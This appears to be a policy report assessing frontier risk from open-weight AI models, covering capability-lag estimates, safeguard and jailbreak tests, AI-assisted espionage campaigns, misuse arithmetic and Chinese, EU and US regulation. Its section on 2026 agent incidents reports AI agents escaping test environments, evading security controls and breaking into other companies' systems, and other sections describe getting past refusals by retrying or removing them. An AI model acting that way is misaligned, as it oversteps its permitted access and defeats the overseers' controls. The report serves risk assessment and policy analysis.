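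Suppliers are a less promising source of pressure. Anthropic had some leverage over Meta when early versions of Muse ran on Anthropic's models, but Meta replaced them once it had its own model, Muse Spark. Meta still needs chips, but chip companies earn more when their customers build faster, so they have little reason to ask Meta to slow down.

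## Measuring how capable and how well guarded the models are

If customers, investors and suppliers can't make a developer careful, an assessor needs to know how dangerous its models are. That depends on how far the models lag behind the most capable ones and how good their safeguards are. Government institutes and independent researchers have measured both for several Chinese open-weight models, but their estimates of the lag range from about two months to about eight.

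### Counting the months

To measure the lag, an assessor finds the first closed model that did as well as the open one and counts the months between their releases. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it three weeks later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, on 11 December 2025. On cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, so its lag there was a little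 over four months, which is the more relevant figure for assessing hacking risk.

The hard part is deciding when two models are similar, because one may be better at mathematics and the other at programming. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that a model solves a task with probability

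p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, which lets it compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

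### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

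| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI interprets them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
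| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains together | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains together | About 8 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as models two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some with private tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74%, seven points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, 34 points behind GPT-5.5.

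Public tasks circulate online, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or not. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimate of the lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

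The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the rule for declaring a match. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and counts a match if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. On Epoch's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3, and the closed model GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, with a range of 150.9 to 161.2. A lenient rule may count these two as level, but a rule requiring the open model to score higher would not. Under that stricter rule, Epoch's estimate of the average lag rises from four months to six.

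Epoch's average also covers the periods between open releases, when the lag grows by a day every day. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as of their release, when the lag is at its shortest. This should make Epoch's figure larger than CAISI's. It is smaller, which suggests that the tests and the matching rule have a big effect on the result.

Open-weight models also seem to fall further behind on longer tasks. AISI gave GLM-5.2 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. It matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. But on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulation it did worse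 than a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

Clark takes this as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. AISI is more cautious, because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

CAISI has an interest in the result. According to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, the Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's work is meant to help advance American leadership in AI. But a British institute using its own tests also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, so national bias probably doesn't explain that result. For cyber misuse, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable range. For general ability, the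 estimates that include private tests suggest 6 to 8 months.

### What the lag leaves out

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks, but CAISI scored it at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both came out in April, after the model that GLM-5.2 matched, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps. That might take four months or much longer.

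The lag also starts when a closed model became available, although its developer may have been using it before then. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models and that its index includes only models with enough public test results. The best open model is therefore probably further behind the best model in existence than the published lags suggest.

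For misuse, whether a model can do a particular harmful task at all may matter more than how far it trails closed models. An open-weight model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous even if closed models are five years ahead of it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe such a threshold in commercial work. They write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. There is a similar sign in security, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, according to a report Epoch AI published in October 2026.

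Lower prices can bring a threshold within reach of more people. AISI calculated that one full-length run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weaker model, about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help a great deal if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it can never get past a certain step.

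### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 occasionally succeeds in tests of cyberattack ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, on ExploitBench and on a network simulation called "The Last Ones". ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scores a model by how far it gets towards a complete attack. On "The Last Ones", the model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

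| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network simulation, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The decimal figures and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

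The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. Small differences between scores also call for some caution, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower on the same benchmark earlier that month.

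The assessment gives no lag in months, but it suggests that K3 was weaker at hacking than its general test scores implied. The Decoder offers a possible explanation, which the institutes did not test. If Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's models, as a White House official alleged and Moonshot denied, those outputs would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, lagging less on cyber tasks than overall, so an assessor can't infer a model's cyber ability from its general ability.

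### Testing whether safeguards hold

Safeguard tests measure how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

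CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which the model builds an attack over many steps but nobody states a malicious purpose. It never refused. It had apparently learned to recognise requests that sound malicious, which is a weak defence against anyone who leaves out the motive. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The biology test didn't check accuracy, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

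GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, although the closed American models resisted longer when CAISI used software to search for new attacks. Hijacking harms the model's users, so customers have more reason to pay for protection against it than for refusals to build attacks, where GLM-5.2 was much weaker.

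The French safety organisation SaferAI reached a harsher conclusion, finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI's findings fit CAISI's result on the ExploitBench tasks but not on openly malicious requests. The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference, so a refusal rate means little unless the tester also describes the requests.

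CAISI calls its findings a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only what people can do with prompts, not what they could do by retraining a private copy. Even without retraining, AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of its cyber tasks by trying again a few times.

Refusals can also hinder defenders, so an assessor should count refusals of legitimate defensive work separately instead of treating every refusal as a success. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, and told TechCrunch that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

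### Comparing a closed model with an open one

To measure what the American models could do, the institutes tested versions unavailable to the public, with the surrounding filters switched off. The scores are right for measuring capability lag, because a filter that blocks a task would make the model look less able than it is, but they are misleading about what an outsider could get from the model.

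| Version | Whose access it resembles |
|---|---|
| Closed model with its filters off | The developer's staff, or a thief with the weights |
| Closed model with its filters on | An ordinary customer |
| Open-weight model as published | Someone who downloads it and runs it unchanged |
| Open-weight model with its refusals removed | A skilled attacker |

For misuse by outsiders, the fair comparison is between the closed model with its filters on and the open-weight model with its refusals removed. CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models in their public configuration, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers without extra filters, as a private user would. It did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. The scores for open-weight models may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do, particularly since AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance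 out of them.

A rough calculation shows how much the filters matter. Suppose the filters on a closed model reduce its score by a fraction b. An outsider gets more from K3 than from the leading American models if

76.2 × (1 − b) < 32.2

which is true when b is above about 58%. By this measure, filters that stopped two-thirds of what the stronger models could do would make K3 the more useful tool for an attacker, although K3 has less than half their ability. The calculation assumes that K3's own safeguards stop nothing, which is consistent with what UK AISI / CAISI observed.

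The real value of b depends on how persistent the attacker is. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Closed models also have serious gaps. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But closed developers can fix these gaps, so an assessor should record how quickly they fix them as well as how often their safeguards fail.

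### What the developers disclose

Outside tests cover only a few models, so for most developers, assessors depend on what the company publishes. According to CAISI, Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Those omissions are understandable if its customers mostly ask about coding.

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The grades therefore predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Moonshot isn't among the nine companies.

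| Company | Possible protection from commercial pressure | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Little | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | Little, except for its open-weight models | C | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Captive users, founders' votes | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | Captive users, controlling owner | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
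| Z.ai | Open weights | D− | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Open weights | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | Captive users, controlling owner | F | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Open weights | F | F | F | D− |

On the index's numerical scale, where a C is worth 2.0, the four companies best known for open weights average 0.64, the three with captive users and powerful founders average 1.33, and Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47. These averages are consistent with commercial pressure improving safety practices, but nine companies are too few to establish that it does. Google DeepMind scored three times as high as xAI, although both have captive users and powerful founders, so the attitude of a company's leaders may matter more than its protection from commercial pressure.

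The index may also be somewhat biased against open release, since one of its indicators is whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is much harder once the weights are public. Nationality doesn't explain the grades well either. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, and the French one, Mistral, came last despite operating under the European Union's AI rules.

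The index is of limited use for state-backed developers because it doesn't grade any government institute. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, unlike the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. The reviewers thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own efforts. Z.ai was nevertheless more open than its Chinese peers, and was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. Of the other companies, xAI and Mistral did not answer it.

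Some information about Chinese models exists, but it is of little use to customers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has tested the safety of Chinese models and found high risks. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. But most of the results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials may know which developer did badly and can press it to improve, but customers can't tell from the same report which model to stop buying.

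## Estimating their share of frontier risk

A model's test scores indicate what an attacker could do with it. To turn them into a share of frontier risk, an assessor also has to know how often people try to misuse models, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Nobody has good figures for all of these. The share also differs so much between misuse, accidents and loss of human control that it is better to estimate each one separately.

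### Why no single percentage exists

Calculating a share of frontier risk requires a total, but the harms have no common unit. Someone would have to decide how many stolen mailboxes equal one pandemic before adding a stolen mailbox to a small chance of a pandemic. The worst outcomes have never happened, so their weight in the total also depends on guesswork. Suppose that a year's observed harms add up to 100 units, 90 of them from open-weight models, and that a catastrophe from a closed model would do 100,000 units of harm. Given the same observations, an assessor who puts the chance of that catastrophe at 0.1% a year would attribute 45% of the risk to open-weight models, while one who puts it at 1% would attribute about 8% to them.

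Deciding which developers to include is also hard. OpenAI's gpt-oss models belong with the open-weight releases, but its other models don't. Alibaba's Qwen models lead the download counts, but the journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that the company had released the latest version of its flagship model without publishing the weights.

One attack may also involve several models. Google's security researchers found an automated hacking system, exploit_agent, that used both frontier models and locally run models, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Attributing the whole attack to each model would make the shares add up to more than 100%. An estimate is useful only if it specifies the type of harm, the period, the releases covered and the alternative they are compared with.

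### A different measure for each risk

For misuse, an assessor should count successful attacks and weight them by the harm they do.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't affect the risk of accidents during development and testing, because these happen before anyone outside can download the model. That risk depends on how many powerful agents the developer runs, what those agents can access and how well the developer contains them. The best measure would be the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent activity, multiplied by each developer's hours.

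Without those hours, investment in computing is a rough substitute. On the 2025 estimates Luong cites, China's main cloud providers would account for at most about 10% of the total invested by them and four American companies. The higher estimate of Chinese spending would raise that to about 22%. But much of that money pays for serving customers rather than training and testing. Developers protected from commercial pressure would also have a far larger share if they included Meta and Google.

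Accidents after release need another measure, and the amount of use matters most. Tse and colleagues describe how a flaw in one popular open model can spread into the many applications that people build on it. Each operator has to install any fix, and some never will. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and it attracts people who want to choose between models, so the figure probably exaggerates Chinese open-weight models' share of all use.

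Past incidents are a poor guide to the risk of loss of control, because no AI system has yet escaped supervision and done large-scale harm. An assessor can instead ask who has models capable of escaping supervision and how closely those models are supervised. The first such model would probably belong to a closed developer, since AISI found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Until an open-weight model caught up, the open-weight share of this risk would be close to zero.

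After the open release of a model capable of escaping control, many more people would be running such models. If 1,000 operators each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of losing control of their copy, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 63%. Tse and colleagues plan to add loss of control to their framework if evidence appears that open release makes it worse, but there could hardly be any such evidence until an open-weight model is capable enough to escape. For now, most of this risk probably lies with the closed developers at the frontier, though a single open release could change that.

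### A worked example of misuse

In this illustrative example, people make 100 harmful attempts a month for 12 months. For the first six months they use closed models, and 2% of the attempts succeed. Then someone publishes an open-weight model, people switch to it for every attempt, and all of the attempts succeed. The closed models account for 12 successes (2% of 600) and the open one for 600, which is 98% of the total of 612.

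If L is the lag in months, c the success rate with closed models and o the success rate with the open one, the open model's share over the year is

share = (12 − L) · o / (L · c + (12 − L) · o)

The number of attempts cancels out of the open share. If the police deterred half of the attackers, successes would halve to 306, but the open share would still be 98%. Each row below changes only one assumption.

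| Assumption changed | Successes with closed models | Successes with the open model | Total | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 600 | 612 | 98% |
| Closed models let 20% succeed | 120 | 600 | 720 | 83% |
| Half of the attempts stay with closed models | 18 | 300 | 318 | 94% |
| The lag is 12 months | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0% |
| Only 5% of attempts on the open model succeed | 12 | 30 | 42 | 71% |

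When 20% succeed with closed models, the open share falls to 83%, even though total successes rise by 108. A government aiming only to reduce the open share could do so by letting closed developers weaken their safeguards.

With a 12-month lag, the open model's share is zero because the model arrives just as the year ends. If the count ran for a second year, the open model would add 1,200 successes. The delay only postpones this harm unless somebody uses the time to prevent it.

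In the last row, defenders do use the six months before the open model arrives to repair the flaws it will be able to exploit, and only 5% of attempts made with it succeed. Successes fall by 93%, from 612 to 42, yet the open share is still 71%. An assessor who looked only at the share would think little had changed. A policy can improve either the share of risk or the total harm while making the other worse.

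The example assumes that every attempt on the open model succeeds, which is deliberately extreme, since even Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack only once in ten attempts. It also treats every success as equally harmful. If each success with a closed model did 50 times as much damage because the model was more capable, the 12 closed-model successes would do as much damage as the 600 open-model successes, and the open share would be 50%.

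The 5% rate may be optimistic about defenders. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster. AI agents can compare a program's code before and after a repair, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Defenders who publish more repairs during the lag also give attackers more to study. How much the lag helps depends largely on how quickly ordinary organisations install updates.

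### Marginal risk

The open model's share includes successes that attackers would have had without it. Marginal risk excludes these and counts only the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) takes the concept from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Without the open model, all 1,200 attempts in the worked example would have used closed models, and 24 would have succeeded. The open model therefore adds 588 successes rather than 600, or 18 rather than 30 when defenders have prepared for it.

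Deciding what counts as an existing tool is difficult. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release added little compared with those open models, but it could have added a good deal compared with a closed model whose filters block dangerous biology questions. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a developer has a reason to prefer the first, because it makes the release look less risky.

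Marginal risk also gives strange results when several developers do the same thing. Suppose two developers publish equally capable open models in the same week. Each can truthfully say its model adds nothing, because attackers would have used the other one, but together the two models add 588 successes. Small increases can also build up across releases, as Tse and colleagues point out. Ten releases that each raised attackers' success rate by a tenth would together multiply it by about 2.6. To estimate what a whole group of developers contributes, an assessor should compare the world with all their releases to the world with none of them.

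In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers what would have happened if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become open-weight in April. He had argued earlier in the autumn that cyber incidents would have increased faster but that the danger would not have been of a new kind. He pointed out that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same threshold, had been public for over a month without much visible change. Then, in late October, there was a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

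A month is too short a test, since attackers need time to adopt a model and victims need time to notice an attack. Lambert's stronger point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for example, works only on someone who visits a prepared website. This is a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks overall, but it does little to change open models' share of the risk, because an attacker with a closed model also has to get people to visit the website.

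A full estimate would also subtract the attacks that open models help to prevent. According to Hall, Hugging Face used an open model against OpenAI's agents because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. In the worked example, an open model would have to prevent 588 successful attacks to offset those it enabled.

### Misuse on record

In October 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack high-value targets (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms.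 A person set the goals and stepped in at important decisions, while the models chose and issued the commands.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. It also said that about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The success rate was therefore roughly 4.5% on the narrow count and 70% on the broad one. Using these rates for the open model in the worked example gives an open share of 69% or 97%, and a total of 39 or 432 successes. The choice of count changes the estimated total elevenfold, even though the campaign is well documented.

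Some of the successes depended heavily on what the attackers already had. To get into one Greek government body, they gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of that body's mail directory, so crediting DeepSeek with the whole intrusion would overstate its marginal risk. But the models did add speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while this system could exceed 1,500.

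Attackers have used closed models for espionage too. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored campaign in which attackers manipulated its programming agent, Claude Code, into trying to break into targets around the world with little human help, according to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*. Anthropic could intervene because the attackers were using its service rather than a private copy of a model.

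The worked example assumes that every attacker moves to the open model, but in practice only some do. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap to run and weakly guarded. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger model, which it thinks is too expensive for them. The most capable open model may therefore not be the most dangerous one when attackers have limited budgets.

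Other Chinese hackers used ChatGPT or Claude Code. Switching between models is easy. ARTEX, the software that ran the DeepSeek attacks, can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

Criminals can also steal access to closed models by breaking into a company's cloud account. NTN24 reports that the fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day. This makes the developer's own customer a victim, with a strong reason to demand better account protection.

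Counts of misuse are biased because a closed developer can see what its users ask for. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to assess. Medium- and high-risk users made up 33% of these cases in the first half of the period and 56% in the second, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026).

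Nobody can compile such a list of misuse attempts for privately run copies of open models. Investigators learn of an attack only if someone detects it, and TeamT5 says that investigators can't always identify the model used. Closed developers' records include many failed attempts, while records of open-model misuse consist mostly of attacks that got far enough for someone to notice. Comparing the two directly would exaggerate both the share of misuse attempts that involve closed models and the success rate of those that involve open ones. The records also depend on where investigators look, since Chinese hacking groups are probably more likely than others to choose a Chinese model.

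These cases show that open-weight models' share of cyber misuse is not near zero. They also make a figure like 98% hard to defend, because skilled attackers still use closed models. A more precise estimate would require a sample of attacks that investigators chose without knowing which model was involved.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The best-known unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 involved systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend heavily on customers and investors. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Anthropic reported that its models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. In a smaller case, a password was reportedly changed during a test of Meta's Muse.

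Open-weight models can also break out of testing environments. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 did so at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to get into other companies' websites.

OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful comparison group because they face commercial pressure. If that pressure reliably prevented accidents, they should have had few. But the number of known incidents depends on how much each developer tests and discloses. Suppose two developers have the same accident rate per agent, but the first runs ten times as many agents and discloses 90% of its incidents, while the second discloses 10%. The public would hear of 90 incidents at the first for every one at the second.

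An incident that affects another company is harder to hide, because the victim may notice and speak up. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have become public even if OpenAI had wanted to keep it quiet. People know about K3's escape because a government institute was running the test. If K3 had done the same thing in Moonshot's own offices, the public would have found out only if Moonshot chose to disclose it.

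Even with this bias, the incidents are hard to reconcile with the idea that customers and investors keep AI development safe. Customers usually can't see how a developer contains its agents, so they can't object until something goes wrong. They may also have made accidents more likely by rewarding faster releases. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had more accidents without commercial pressure, but there is no comparable developer free of that pressure whose accidents outsiders can count.

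In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, accusing it of having inadequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejected the allegations and said it had investigated the incident, strengthened its security and published technical and independent reports.

### What pressure on closed developers can achieve

The worked example also gives a rough idea of how many successful attacks commercial pressure can prevent. Suppose that it persuades closed developers to cut attackers' success rate from 20% to 2%. This prevents 108 of the 120 successes (90%) that would otherwise occur in the six months before the open model arrives, but only 15% of the 720 that would otherwise occur over the whole year. If defenders use the lag to hold the success rate on the open model to 5%, the year's total without commercial pressure falls to 150,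 and the same 108 prevented successes are 72% of it.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. This is largely true after the open model is released, but he leaves out the months before, when strict safeguards on closed models prevent most of the harm and give defenders time to prepare.

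It is unclear how far commercial pressure explains closed developers' safeguards. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, says that Western models have much stricter guardrails, which take much more effort to bypass. Customers may have contributed to this, but so may staff, fear of lawsuits and leaders' beliefs.

There is little reason to think that exposing more developers to commercial pressure would prevent many accidents during testing, since OpenAI was already exposed to it when its agents escaped. It is more important that someone inspect how developers contain their most capable agents, whoever pays for the work.

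## Choosing among laws, export rules and agreements between states

A government can order an inspection and, unlike a customer, can forbid a release. But it can do this only to people within its jurisdiction, and a ban can prevent much less once a developer has published a model's weights. For each legal measure, an assessor should ask whom it covers, when it applies, what happens to a developer that ignores it, and how it could fail.

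| Lever | Whom it reaches | When it applies | Sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public AI services | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Before the service opens | Refusal or suspension of the service | Mostly concerns content, and stops at the border |
| China's draft export controls | Chinese companies sending listed technology abroad | Before the transfer | Refusal of a licence, penalties for exporting without one | Near-automatic approval for open releases |
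| EU AI Act | Developers supplying general-purpose models in the EU | Before and after release | Fines, orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Cannot reach private copies |
| US federal review | Developers that agree to take part | Before release | None in the review itself | Apparently leaves out open-weight models |
| US state laws | Developers above a set size | Before and after release | Civil penalties | Can miss a capable developer with few sales |
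| US–China talks | The two governments | Mainly after an incident | None | Neither side has to restrain its developers |

### China's rules for AI services

A developer's home government has the best chance of stopping a release, because it can reach the company's offices, staff and bank accounts while the weights are still private. China has used this power mainly to regulate AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China may have to file the service with the authorities. It must document where its training data came from, pass tests covering 31 listed risks, and submit an emergency plan for answers that break the rules, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication.

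Most of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers, such as challenges to state power, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to break into a company's network. The rules also cover only services for the public in China, so they apply to a developer's own chatbot there but not to a copy of the model's weights in Brazil. They are still useful for frontier risk because companies serving the Chinese public are used to giving test results to a regulator. The regulator could add tests for hacking or biology without building a new system.

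China's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with frontier risk more directly. It was first published in September 2024 and last updated in September 2026. The 2025 version already listed loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons among the risks, and warned that defects in an open model can spread to products built on it. But the framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

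Binding rules for open models may follow. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the Chinese government may introduce "tiered governance", presumably with stricter treatment for riskier models. In early November 2026 the country's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers, according to Ding and Anderson. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends tiers, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model, but it found no commonly adopted standard anywhere for making that decision.

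### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export others. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among those 23.

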